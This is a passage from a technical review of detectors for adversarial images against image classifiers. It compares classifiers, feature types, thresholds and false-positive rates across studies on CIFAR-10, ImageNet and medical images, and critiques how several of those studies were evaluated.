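PGD images were the exception. The combined detector missed them, and Gorbett and Blanchard advise training a separate model for them. The base classifier gave PGD images a probability of nearly 100% on average, which was higher than for correctly classified images, while other kinds of error had lower probabilities. A linear boundary has trouble separating errors that fall on both sides of the correctly classified images, as logistic regression does with uncertainty.

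The combined detector also had a high false-positive rate on ImageNet. Its AUC was 94.1%, but it flagged 27.7% of correctly classified images when set to catch 95% of the errors.

When Gorbett and Blanchard left FGSM out of the training set, the AUC on FGSM fell from 99.9% to 82.2%. Leaving out corrupted pictures reduced the AUC on those pictures only from 99.8% to 95.2%. One linear SVM is therefore enough to detect several kinds of bad input if it is trained on examples of each and PGD has its own model.

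The activations may not always be necessary. *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores* (2021) trains an SVM on the class scores alone and reports that the SVM can detect several attacks at once.

### Training on clean pictures only

A one-class classifier needs no adversarial images for training, because it learns a boundary around the clean data and rejects anything outside it. Craighero and colleagues argue that this suits adversarial detection because clean images are plentiful and attacks are hard to characterise in advance. The main setting of a one-class SVM is ν, which caps the fraction of training images that fall outside the boundary.

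NIC (neural-network invariant checking) builds its whole detector from one-class SVMs. For each layer, one SVM checks the activations and another checks how the predictions available at that layer relate to those at the next. A final SVM combines all their outputs. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested NIC against attackers unaware of the detector. On CIFAR-10, it detected an average of 78.7% of adversarial images across 18 attack settings, at a false-positive rate of 10.1%. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, it detected all PGD images but only 43.6% of FGSM images.

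On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, NIC caught 100% of the pictures from every white-box attack, again at a false-positive rate of about 10%. This result needs checking, because the SVMs would give the same figures if the false-positive rate had been measured on pictures they had trained on. Aldahdooh and colleagues set ν to 0.1 in the final SVM, so it should reject about 10% of its training pictures whatever the data. The per-layer SVMs trained on activations also used a narrow kernel (σ of about 0.7) on lists of up to 5,000 numbers, so they may accept only pictures they have stored and reject all others.

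Deep neural rejection (DNR), which Sotgiu and colleagues proposed in 2020, also trains only on clean pictures. Its SVMs predict the picture's class instead of judging directly whether it is adversarial. In the version that Aldahdooh and colleagues tested, it works as follows:

1. Train three RBF-SVMs to predict the class, each from the activations of a different late layer.
2. Give their class scores to a fourth RBF-SVM, which predicts the class again. With ten classes, it receives 30 numbers.
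3. Reject the picture if the fourth SVM's highest class score is below a threshold. Set the threshold so that the system rejects 10% of clean pictures.

The fourth SVM should train on scores for images that were not used to train the first three, because SVMs tend to give overconfident scores to their own training images.

With an RBF kernel, an SVM's score for a class falls with distance from that class's training pictures, so an unusual picture can get a low score for every class. A linear classifier instead grows more confident as a picture moves away from the boundary, even if no training picture is nearby. Using several layers also makes it possible to check whether they indicate the same class. Suppose an attack makes a dog look like a cat to the network. The features from the earliest of the three layers may still indicate "dog" while those from the other two indicate "cat". That combination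 is rare in clean pictures, so the fourth SVM's highest score might be only 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject the picture.

In tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, DNR detected on average 67.2% of adversarial images on MNIST, 34.5% on SVHN and 27.2% on CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 10%. It flagged only 4.3% of CIFAR-10 images attacked with BIM at 8/255, a lower rate than for clean images. A likely reason is that the three layers DNR uses come just before the final one. BIM can push an image so far into the wrong class that all three layers indicate the same wrong label.

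### The same features with two classifiers

Lorenz and colleagues isolated the effect of the classifier most clearly, by training logistic regression and a random forest on the same features. These were either plain LID, with one score per layer, or multiLID, which keeps the log-ratio for each neighbour. Each training set had 1,600 clean and 1,600 attacked images.

When training and test images came from the same attack, using a random forest added little to multiLID, whose AUC was at least 99.8% even with logistic regression.

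The classifiers performed differently when Lorenz and colleagues trained a detector on one attack and tested it on the other five. Each cell in the next table gives the average AUC, then the average accuracy, for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Half of the test images were clean, so guessing gives 50% on both.

| Training attack | LID, logistic regression | LID, forest | multiLID, logistic regression | multiLID, forest |
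|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.0 / 50.0 | 77.0 / 58.5 | 94.5 / 50.0 | 94.3 / 75.8 |
| BIM | 53.8 / 51.0 | 97.1 / 82.1 | 95.3 / 50.0 | 97.4 / 84.4 |
| PGD | 53.7 / 50.5 | 96.5 / 83.6 | 94.7 / 50.0 | 96.9 / 86.0 |
| AutoAttack | 50.4 / 50.0 | 83.8 / 67.5 | 87.4 / 50.0 | 86.0 / 73.0 |
| DeepFool | 72.3 / 50.6 | 95.4 / 85.4 | 92.9 / 50.0 | 95.1 / 74.8 |
| CW | 71.1 / 54.4 | 94.0 / 85.6 | 92.6 / 50.0 | 94.4 / 73.3 |

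The random forest does far better than logistic regression on both measures with plain LID. With multiLID, the two classifiers rank images about equally well, but logistic regression's classifications are no better than chance.

The size of the gap on plain LID is doubtful, however. After training on FGSM, logistic regression had an AUC of exactly 50.0% on four of the five other attacks, with no variation. An uninformative score would give an AUC slightly above or below 50%, so exactly 50% suggests that every picture got the same score and each comparison counted as a tie. This can happen when the weighted sum is so large that the computer rounds every probability to 1. Ranking pictures by the sum instead would avoid the ties. The 27-point gap between 50.0% and 77.0% may therefore come partly from rounding, which makes it weak evidence that the problem needs a curved boundary.

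### A good ranking with a bad threshold

A detector can have an accuracy of 50.0% and an AUC of 94.5% because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose three clean pictures score 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, and three pictures from an unfamiliar attack score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Every attacked picture scores higher than every clean one, so the AUC is 100%. With the usual threshold of 0.5, however, the detector classifies all six as clean, so its accuracy is 50%.

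The forest can fail in the same way. On CIFAR-100, a forest trained on plain LID scores from BIM reached an AUC of 98.1% on CW images, but its accuracy was 50.4%. The detector looks excellent by AUC alone but misses nearly every CW image. Moving the threshold could fix this if the high AUC is genuine.

It may not be. The same CIFAR-100 results have an odd pattern:

| Training attack | Test attack | Forest on LID, AUC |
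|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | PGD | 100.0% |
| DeepFool | AutoAttack | 46.2% |
| PGD | CW | 93.6% |
| AutoAttack | CW | 52.4% |

AutoAttack starts with an improved version of PGD, which should be enough to fool an undefended network on nearly every image. PGD and AutoAttack images should therefore be similar, yet swapping one for the other drops the result from near perfect to near chance.

Clean pictures shared between the training set for one attack and the test set for another could explain this. A forest gives very low scores to clean pictures it has memorised, so almost any new picture scores higher, including attacked pictures that the forest still classifies as clean. The AUC is then close to 100% and the accuracy close to 50%. BIM, PGD, DeepFool and CW may have shared clean pictures while FGSM and AutoAttack used others. Lorenz and colleagues drew a random subset of 2,000 pictures for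 each attack, but they don't say whether the cross-attack tests excluded clean pictures from the training set. Until someone repeats the tests with new clean pictures, the forest's cross-attack AUCs are best read as upper limits.

A random forest is not always the better choice for unseen attacks either. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) compared several classifiers on features from VGG16 and a vision transformer, using printed adversarial patches as the attacks. When the same patch appeared in training and testing, the best classifier was AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees and concentrates on examples that earlier trees got wrong. On VGG16 features, it was 99.3% accurate on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and 99.0% accurate on ImageNet. The random forest was at most 0.3 percentage points behind.

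Kumar and Agarwal then trained on one patch and tested on nine others. AdaBoost and the forest lost the most accuracy. The best detector was scikit-learn's SGD classifier with default settings, which amounts to a linear SVM, trained on the transformer's features. It reached 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Logistic regression also has a linear boundary but reached only about 73% on COCO with the same features, so the training method mattered as well as the shape of the boundary.

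Trees may do badly here because they can rely on a few activations that happen to identify the training patch, while a linear SVM spreads its weights over many. Another threshold failure could also explain part of the loss, which can't be ruled out because Kumar and Agarwal report accuracy but not AUC. Patches also differ greatly from small changes spread over the whole image. It is sensible to train both a forest and a linear model, then choose between them by testing on an attack that neither was trained on.

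### Building the training set

The builder should split the original pictures into training and test groups before attacking them, so that every noisy or attacked copy stays in the same group as its original. Otherwise the training set might contain the FGSM copy of a picture and the test set its BIM copy, and the detector could succeed by recognising the picture. The split also prevents the overlap in clean pictures suspected in the results of Lorenz and colleagues.

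In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far divide the labelled training images into four groups: 20% for finding useful activations, 50% for training the detector, 15% for choosing the best version and 15% for setting the threshold. They don't use the official test set until the end.

#### Noisy pictures

Noisy copies of clean images belong in the "clean" class, as in the LID procedure. For attacks that alter only a few pixels, Aldahdooh and colleagues randomly flip the same number of pixels instead of adding noise to the whole image. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the false-positive rate on random noise as its main measure of whether a detector is usable.

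*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) examines a system in which one device computes the early layers of a network and sends the activations to another device over a noisy connection. The noise made clean activations overlap heavily with adversarial ones. A detector given information about the noise consistently outperformed one without that information.

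Noisy copies also unbalance the training set, because clean and noisy images together outnumber attacked ones two to one. If the scores carry little information, logistic regression gives every image a probability of about one third of being attacked. This is below the usual threshold of one half, so the detector flags none of them.

This probably explains some strange results in the tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues. Against a weak version of PGD on CIFAR-10, the LID detector caught 0.0% of adversarial images and flagged 0.0% of clean ones. Against a stronger version, it caught 48.2% and flagged 24.7%. The first result shows only that no score reached the threshold, so LID may still contain information about the weak attack. Giving adversarial images twice the weight in training restores the balance, and setting the threshold on clean images makes the two results comparable.

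#### Mixing attacks

A detector trained on one attack may learn features specific to that attack. Training on several attacks reduces this risk, but the classifier must then handle attacks that move the same score in opposite directions, which favours a forest or a neural network over logistic regression. The training data should also cover several perturbation budgets, including small ones, because the detectors of Metzen and colleagues generalised better from small budgets to large ones than the reverse.

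At least one attack should be held out of training to estimate how well the detector performs on new attacks. SafetyNet lost relatively little on attacks it had not trained on, but the drop of nearly 18 points on FGSM in Gorbett and Blanchard's test shows that a small loss can't be assumed. The held-out attack should also be of a different kind from those used in training. BIM and PGD are almost the same attack, so training on BIM and testing on PGD is a poor test of performance on new attacks.

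### Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

A detector's owner usually has plenty of clean images but doesn't know what attacks to expect, so the threshold should come from clean images alone. The owner scores a set of clean images that the detector has not trained on, chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, and sets the threshold so that only this share of the images scores higher. With 1,000 clean images and a target of 5%, the threshold lies between the 50th and 51st highest scores.

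*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does this for models that process both pictures and text. Its score is the number of attack-related features that a picture activates, and its example target is 2%. The paper treats the target as a guaranteed maximum, but this holds only for the pictures used to set the threshold. With 1,000 clean pictures and a target of 5%, the rate on new pictures of the same kind will typically be between 4.3% and 5.7%. The rate can be much higher on pictures of a different kind, as Yun and colleagues found with pixelated images.

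A single threshold may also treat classes unequally. If clean pictures of cats tend to score higher than clean pictures of lorries, a common threshold rejects too many of the cats. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each predicted class, at the 95th percentile of its clean scores, and use a common threshold for any class with fewer than 20 pictures. False-positive rates on three datasets were 5.1% to 5.6%. Their split of CIFAR-10 leaves about 750 pictures per class for setting the threshold. The same split of CIFAR-100 would leave about 75, so each threshold would depend on the four highest scores.

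The rarer attacks are, the lower the target false-positive rate should be. If one picture in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate produces 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones per 100,000 pictures, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. The next table adds lower false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | Clean pictures flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
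|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

The table is generous, because it keeps the detection rate at 95% throughout. In practice, raising the threshold also lets more attacks through.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about systems that monitor computer networks for intruders, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits it. The detectors of Axelsson's time were unusable because none got below about one false alarm in 1,000 harmless events. Most machine-learning detectors in the 2022 review were still closer to one in 100.

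A very low false-positive rate is also hard to measure. With a target of 0.1% and 1,000 clean pictures, the threshold depends on a single picture. With 10,000, about ten lie above the threshold, and the true rate could still easily be a third higher or lower. Many test sets in this field are too small to show whether a detector would work at the false-positive rate it would need.

The calculation changes if the owner can respond to an alarm with little effort, for example by asking for a second photograph. It also changes if an attacker sends many pictures in a row, because adversarial images are then no longer rare.

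### Recent detectors for unseen attacks

The detector in *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 51 statistics computed from the image itself instead of the base classifier's activations. It therefore doesn't need retraining when the owner replaces the base classifier. Nine of the statistics describe the image's mix of coarse and fine detail, 39 describe how brightness changes from pixel to pixel, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images.

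They compared three downstream classifiers: an RBF-SVM, a small neural network and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, the ready-made collection of adversarial images. None was adapted to the detector. The table shows results averaged over the four attacks. Its last row is for a detector based on ReLU on/off patterns, from a 2023 paper by Jamil and colleagues.

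| Detector | Training attack, accuracy | Other attacks, accuracy | Other attacks, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens, RBF-SVM | 98.1% | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| FeatureLens, neural network | 99.5% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| FeatureLens, XGBoost | 99.7% | 95.2% | 99.6% |
| ReLU patterns | 98.5% | 84.9% | 84.4% |

The average figures for other attacks are slightly inflated because they include a mixed test set that also contains the training attack. Yang and colleagues name XGBoost as the best overall, and it does have the highest AUC. The RBF-SVM has the lowest AUC of the three but the highest accuracy on other attacks, so its threshold carried over better. XGBoost might well have the highest accuracy too if the threshold were set on clean pictures.

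Detectors that use activation codes may generalise poorly to attacks they weren't trained on. The ReLU detector nearly matched FeatureLens on the training attack, but its score fell by more than 13 points on the others. SafetyNet also uses on/off patterns but classifies them differently, so its score might fall less.

FeatureLens's figures need a further check because statistics computed from the image itself also depend on how the file was resized, compressed or saved. If clean and attacked images were processed differently, the detector could tell them apart by the processing rather than the attack. Passing clean images through the same steps as the attacked ones would rule this out. The description of the data is also inconsistent, because DAmageNet is described as reserved for testing but the results include detectors trained on it.

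*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes a detector that also works without access to the base classifier or knowledge of the attack. It uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions as comparable lists of numbers. Even small attacks shift a picture's list noticeably, so the detector scores each picture by its cosine similarity to a small set of captions written for this task.

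Vashagh and Razavi-Far take the opposite route in *Learning to Verify* and train a complete second network, the verifier, to check the base classifier. They name the method signature-guided training:

1. For each class, find up to 256 late-layer units that best separate clean pictures of the class from attacked pictures that the base classifier wrongly puts in it. The typical clean activations of these units are the class's signature.
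2. Copy the base classifier. Freeze the original and continue training the copy, which becomes the verifier.
3. Attack the training pictures with PGD at 8/255. The attack tries to make the base classifier predict a chosen wrong class, make the verifier miss the true one, and bring the activations close to the wrong class's signature.
4. Train the verifier to give these pictures their true labels, while keeping its predictions on clean pictures close to those of the base classifier.
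5. In use, discard the signatures. The suspicion score is 1 minus the verifier's probability for the class that the base classifier predicted.

If the base classifier predicts "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 10%, the score is 0.9. The system runs each network once per picture.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far report detection results only for attacks aimed at both the verifier and the base classifier. They give none for attackers unaware of the verifier, so their method can't be ranked against FeatureLens. On CIFAR-10, training with signatures lowered the AUC under PGD from 83.2% to 79.1% but improved accuracy on clean pictures. Without training on attacks against the verifier, the AUC fell to about 1%.

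The verifier generalised well to new attacks of the same type. Its AUCs on two L∞ attacks absent from training were within 0.1 points of the PGD result. But under a CW-style attack with an L2 limit, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 64.5%.

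## Comparing the detectors on the same images

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers usually use different base classifiers, attacks and images. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by testing DFeat, QFeat, KD and LID on the same attacked images. Their 2019 study is the main evidence on how raw and rounded features compare with density and dimension scores.

### Four detectors on medical images

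The study covers three tasks with two classes each. Fundoscopy pictures show the retina, and the classifier separates diabetic eye disease that needs a referral from milder cases and healthy eyes. The chest X-rays show either a collapsed lung or no abnormality. Dermoscopy pictures are magnified photographs of malignant or benign skin growths.

| Task | Pictures for training the classifier | For training the detectors | For testing the detectors | Classifier's accuracy on clean pictures |
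|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundoscopy | 75,397 | 8,515 | 2,129 | 91.03% |
| Chest X-ray | 53,219 | 6,706 | 1,677 | 93.99% |
| Dermoscopy | 18,438 | 426 | 107 | 87.62% |

The base classifier for each task was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Ma and colleagues replaced its top layer with a dense layer of 128 units, a dropout layer and an output layer, trained the network on the medical images, and then froze its weights.

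They then attacked the pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, using FGSM, 40 steps of BIM, and 20 steps each of PGD and an L∞ version of CW. All four attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. The main attack results use a budget of 1/255, and the detection tests presumably do too, though the paper doesn't say so. The networks take pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, so if the budget applies on that scale, it is only half a brightness step.

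DFeat, QFeat and KD used the 128-unit layer, while LID used every layer. The downstream classifier was a random forest for DFeat, an SVM for QFeat, and logistic regression for KD and LID. Each detector trained and tested on the same attack. These are the AUCs:

| Task | Attack | DFeat | QFeat | KD | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundoscopy | FGSM | 99.97% | 98.87% | 100% | 94.20% |
| | BIM | 100% | 99.82% | 100% | 99.63% |
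| | PGD | 100% | 99.91% | 100% | 99.52% |
| | CW | 99.99% | 99.95% | 100% | 99.20% |
| Chest X-ray | FGSM | 99.97% | 87.63% | 99.29% | 78.40% |
| | BIM | 100% | 96.35% | 100% | 96.92% |
| | PGD | 100% | 92.07% | 100% | 95.20% |
| | CW | 100% | 99.16% | 100% | 96.74% |
| Dermoscopy | FGSM | 98.65% | 86.53% | 100% | 64.83% |
| | BIM | 99.77% | 89.27% | 100% | 95.37% |
| | PGD | 99.48% | 95.45% | 100% | 92.72% |
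| | CW | 99.78% | 93.92% | 100% | 95.90% |

KD scores at least 99.29% in every test, and DFeat at least 98.65%. They differ by at most 1.35 points, so these tests are too easy to show which is better. DFeat beats QFeat in all 12 comparisons, by 0.04 to 12.34 points. QFeat beats LID in eight of the 12, including all three FGSM tests.

### How much of the ranking is reliable

DFeat and QFeat use different classifiers as well as different features, so DFeat's lead doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. The random forest may suit this problem better than the SVM. Ma and colleagues don't report how many levels they rounded to, where they put the thresholds or which kernel the SVM used. A badly placed threshold could account for much of the gap. Testing both kinds of features with both classifiers would separate the effect of rounding from that of the classifier.

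KD and LID share a classifier but use different layers. LID's logistic regression has to learn a weight for every layer, which is hard with only 426 dermoscopy pictures for training. This may be one reason its FGSM score is lowest on that task. LID may also have benefited from the problem described earlier, in which an attacked picture's clean original is among its reference pictures. Ma and colleagues computed the features in batches of 100 but don't say what each batch contained.

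The dermoscopy test set is small enough for chance to matter. Its 107 pictures include some that the classifier mislabelled, and leaving those out gives about 94. A standard approximation by Hanley and McNeil estimates the standard error of an AUC. With *n* clean and *n* attacked pictures and an AUC of A, it is

SE² ≈ [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / n²

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For A = 0.9 and n = 94, the three terms in the numerator are 0.09, 0.76 and 3.96. Dividing their sum by 8,836 and taking the square root gives 0.023, or 2.3 points. The formula treats the clean and attacked pictures as independent, which they are not, so this is a rough figure.

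QFeat's 2.7-point lead over LID on dermoscopy PGD and LID's 2-point lead on CW could therefore easily be due to chance. DFeat's 12-point lead over QFeat on FGSM is too large to be easily explained by chance. On chest X-rays, the standard error at an AUC of 90% is only about 0.6 points, so the gaps there are more trustworthy.

KD's 100% on dermoscopy FGSM is odd because some of the attacks failed. The classifier labelled 467 of the 533 clean dermoscopy pictures correctly (the 87.62% in the first table). Its reported accuracy after FGSM, 29.98%, is 140 out of 467, so 140 attacked pictures kept their correct label. Ma and colleagues may have left these pictures out of the detection test without saying so. If they included them, KD ranked all 140 as more suspicious than every clean picture, so it was responding to something other than a change to the wrong class.

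### The perfect transfer results

Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on FGSM or PGD and tested each on the three other attacks. All 18 results across the three tasks are 100%. Ma and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on one attack also work on others.

It isn't clear which detector achieved this, because the paper names QFeat in the text but DFeat in the table's caption. Either way, the results are better than those for detectors tested on the same attack they were trained on, even though an unfamiliar attack should make detection harder. On dermoscopy, QFeat scored between 86.53% and 95.45% in the main comparison, and DFeat between 98.65% and 99.78%.

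For the transfer tests, Ma and colleagues trained the detector on both the detector-training and detector-testing pictures, then tested it on the same two groups under a different attack. The detector had therefore already seen the clean test pictures, and the attacked ones were new versions of the same originals. A random forest that has memorised the clean pictures can easily reach 100% in such a test, so the 100% results are not usable evidence of transfer. A valid test would attack pictures that were not used in training.

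### A second medical comparison

Yao and colleagues tested six detectors on three other medical datasets. These contain 3,663 retinal photographs, 5,863 chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, and 1,486 brain CT volumes showing bleeding from one of four causes. They set aside 80% of the images for the classifier and dropped those it mislabelled, then used 70% of the remainder to train the detectors and 30% to test them. That leaves roughly 220 retinal, 320 chest and 75 brain images for testing.

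The attacks were PGD, CW and two variants of BIM, called MIM and TIM. MIM adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones, and TIM optimises the change over several shifted copies of the image. All attacks had an L∞ limit of 1/256 and targeted a particular wrong class. The next table gives the AUCs for attacks that did not take the detectors into account, in the order MIM, TIM, PGD and CW.

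| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| KD | 98.8 / 99.3 / 99.4 / 99.5% | 100 / 99.3 / 100 / 99.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 100 / 100 / 100 / 99.8% | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100% |
| LID | 98.8 / 98.0 / 99.6 / 98.8% | 100 / 99.6 / 100 / 99.2% |
| RBF-SVM on activations | 96.9 / 99.6 / 99.8 / 99.8% | 100 / 98.5 / 100 / 100% |
| Neural networks on activations | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100% |
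| Dropout uncertainty | 89.9 / 88.5 / 61.9 / 93.0% | 100 / 94.6 / 49.2 / 98.3% |

On the brain scans, all the detectors reached 100% against every attack, except that Yao and colleagues give no result there for the neural networks.

The study adds the Mahalanobis distance, which Ma and colleagues left out. This detector does at least as well as KD and LID throughout. The neural networks, trained on the activations of every layer, do equally well. As in the first study, the best detectors are so close to perfect that their ranking means little.

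Yao and colleagues describe the RBF-SVM's input as the features of the penultimate layer and mention no quantising. The detector's AUCs on chest X-rays run from 98.5% to 100%, whereas QFeat with an SVM scored between 87.63% and 99.16% in the earlier study. Since an SVM can do very well on this kind of problem, quantising is a more likely cause of QFeat's lower scores. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies used different X-rays, networks and attacks.

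Uncertainty was the only weak detector. On retinal images attacked with PGD, it caught 9.1% at a false-positive rate of 10%, slightly worse than random guessing. PGD can keep pushing an image further into the wrong class after the label flips, much like the version of BIM that defeated uncertainty in earlier tests. Yao and colleagues limited CW's margin to the average gap between the top two logits, which may be why uncertainty did better against CW.

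### The same scores on ordinary photographs

Lorenz and colleagues list KD, LID and Mahalanobis results for the same type of wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Some of the results come from their own tests, which used a budget of 8/255 for FGSM, BIM and PGD, and others come from the 2021 paper by Yang and colleagues mentioned earlier.

| Detector | Source of the figures | FGSM | BIM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
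| KD | Yang, 2021 | 85.74% | 94.82% | 94.59% | 94.75% |
| LID | Yang, 2021 | 93.60% | 95.20% | 93.19% | 94.32% |
| Mahalanobis | Yang, 2021 | 98.69% | 97.66% | 95.38% | 97.36% |
| Mahalanobis | Lorenz | 99.34% | 99.61% | 99.66% | 96.54% |
| LID on 13 ReLU layers | Lorenz | 99.81% | 95.73% | 93.02% | 98.81% |

In the 2021 figures, Mahalanobis leads on every attack. KD is far behind LID on FGSM but slightly ahead on PGD and CW. In the last two rows, LID with more layers beats Mahalanobis on FGSM and CW. The two Mahalanobis rows differ by 4.3 points on PGD, which is more than the gap between KD and Mahalanobis in the 2021 figures for BIM, PGD or CW. A lead of a few points in one paper is therefore weak evidence for choosing one score over another.

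Lorenz and colleagues also include a detector that measures the mix of coarse and fine detail, either in the picture or in the network's feature maps. Both versions scored at least 99.29% on FGSM, BIM and PGD. On CW, which changes the picture very little, the picture version scored 63.23% and the feature-map version 96.89%, so using the feature maps clearly helps to detect attacks of this kind.

### Eight detectors under 18 attack settings

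Aldahdooh and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running eight detectors with public code on the same classifiers and attacks. They didn't test SafetyNet but, based on its original paper, rated its detection at 80–89% on CIFAR-10 and 70–79% on ImageNet. They also left the Mahalanobis distance and any detector resembling Ma and colleagues' DFeat out of their tests.

The next table gives average detection rates over 19 attack settings on MNIST and 18 on CIFAR-10, with false-positive rates in brackets. The attackers had full access to the classifier and ignored the detector. The detection rates exclude failed attacks.

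| Detector | What it checks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD with uncertainty | density and dropout variation | 53.0% (2.3%) | 46.3% (3.9%) |
| LID | growth in neighbours at each layer | 76.1% (1.2%) | 67.1% (10.0%) |
| NSS | 18 statistics of the picture's brightness | 77.2% (0.0%) | 47.9% (6.6%) |
| Feature squeezing | disagreement with simplified copies | 94.6% (5.3%) | 43.9% (5.1%) |
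| MagNet | error when a network reconstructs the picture | 78.7% (0.2%) | 10.1% (0.8%) |
| DNR | SVM class scores from three late layers | 67.2% (10.0%) | 27.2% (10.0%) |
| SFAD | confidence of extra classifiers on late layers | 90.0% (10.8%) | 51.7% (10.9%) |
| NIC | one-class SVMs at every layer | 99.8% (10.1%) | 78.7% (10.1%) |

NIC has the highest detection rates, but it rejects one clean picture in ten. The detectors that train only on clean pictures have a false-positive rate set in advance, which Aldahdooh and colleagues put at between 1% and 10%. For KD and LID, the rate depends on the attack used in training, and LID's ranged from 0% to 24.7% on CIFAR-10.

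This makes the detection rates impossible to rank directly. If one picture in 100 were adversarial, then at the CIFAR-10 rates above, about 7% of NIC's alarms would be correct, compared with 11% for KD with uncertainty and 12% for MagNet, but MagNet would miss nine attacks in ten. Moving each detector's threshold would change these figures, so a proper ranking needs detection rates at one shared false-positive rate, which the study doesn't give.

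The choice of bandwidth may also disadvantage KD. Aldahdooh and colleagues used the same bandwidth, 0.26, for CIFAR-10 and for the DenseNet they trained on Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, KD with uncertainty flagged no images in seven of the 17 settings, and they name the bandwidth as one likely cause.

MNIST looks easier than CIFAR-10, but how much easier depends on the detector. Feature squeezing and MagNet score 51 and 69 points lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, while KD with uncertainty scores only 7 points lower. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that the MNIST classifier concentrates on the digit, whereas the CIFAR-10 classifier also uses the texture around the object. A simpler explanation is that FGSM and BIM were allowed larger changes on MNIST (budgets of 32/255 to 80/255) than on CIFAR-10 (8/255 to 32/255), and larger changes are easier to detect by simplifying or reconstructing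 the image.

### Are attacks on medical images easier to detect?

Ma and colleagues say adversarial medical images are easier to detect than adversarial photographs, because detectors often score below 80% on photographs under attacks such as FGSM and BIM. KD often did in the older CIFAR-10 tests. But LID scored only 64.83% and 78.40% against FGSM on two of the medical tasks, below every LID result in the CIFAR-10 table above. Deep features also work well on photographs. The linear SVM that Gorbett and Blanchard trained on CIFAR-10 activations and class probabilities had AUCs of at least 98% on FGSM, PGD and CW.

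Several explanations are available for the difference that remains.

#### Simple features and misplaced attention

Ma and colleagues observed that late-layer activations cover only a small part of the grid for a medical image but a large part for a photograph. A small distortion should therefore stand out more in a medical image. They also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most affect a class score. Attacks moved the highlighted region from a cat's ear to its face in a photograph, but from the lesion to irrelevant tissue in medical images.

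The evidence is a handful of example images with no measurements. The shift in attention may also simply result from the changed label. If the attack changes the label from "diseased" to "healthy" and the map follows the new label, there is no lesion for the map to highlight.

Ma and colleagues also argue that a ResNet-50 is too complex for these tasks, which makes its output change sharply when the image changes slightly. That may explain why the attacks succeed so easily, but it doesn't explain why they are easy to detect. Aldahdooh and colleagues list overly complex networks as one possible reason attacks on photographs are hard to detect.

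#### Features that move further

The steady push in one direction that Yao and colleagues derive can't fully explain the detectors' scores. It holds for every unit only when there are two classes, but the detectors still scored 100% on the brain scans, which have four.

Their stress test is more relevant. In it, ten steps of BIM at 1/256 moved the features of medical images further than those of photographs. The comparison with CIFAR-10 is unfair because a 256 by 256 pixel medical image has 64 times as many values for the attacker to change. ImageNet images are normally about the same size as the medical ones, so image size is unlikely to explain the difference between those two.

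#### Attacks that go further than they need to

The attacks on medical images may be easy to detect because they are stronger than they need to be to fool the classifier. On chest X-rays, PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.3/255 already cut the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' classifier to 0.56%. A limit of 1/255 is more than three times as large, so the attack can push the image further into the wrong class.

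The CIFAR-10 results of Aldahdooh and colleagues show how much this could matter. Each row of the next table is a version of PGD, from weakest to strongest. The detectors were trained on attacks against the base classifier. The last two columns test them on attacks made against a substitute network, which had the same design apart from one extra dropout layer. False-positive rates are in brackets and are the same for the transferred attacks.

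| PGD budget | Classifier's accuracy after the direct attack | KD with uncertainty | LID | KD with uncertainty, transferred attack | LID, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.3125 | 8.2% | 0.1% (0.1%) | 51.8% (23.4%) | 0.7% | 17.8% |
| L2, 0.5 | 5.5% | 55.0% (9.3%) | 78.0% (17.7%) | 11.3% | 12.8% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 0.8% | 92.3% (1.0%) | 94.4% (1.8%) | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| L∞, 16/255 | 0.3% | 99.9% (0.0%) | 99.2% (0.3%) | 0.3% | 0.8% |

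Detection is as good on photographs as on medical pictures under the strongest direct attack, but it is poor on photographs under the weakest, even though that attack already fools the classifier on nearly all the pictures.

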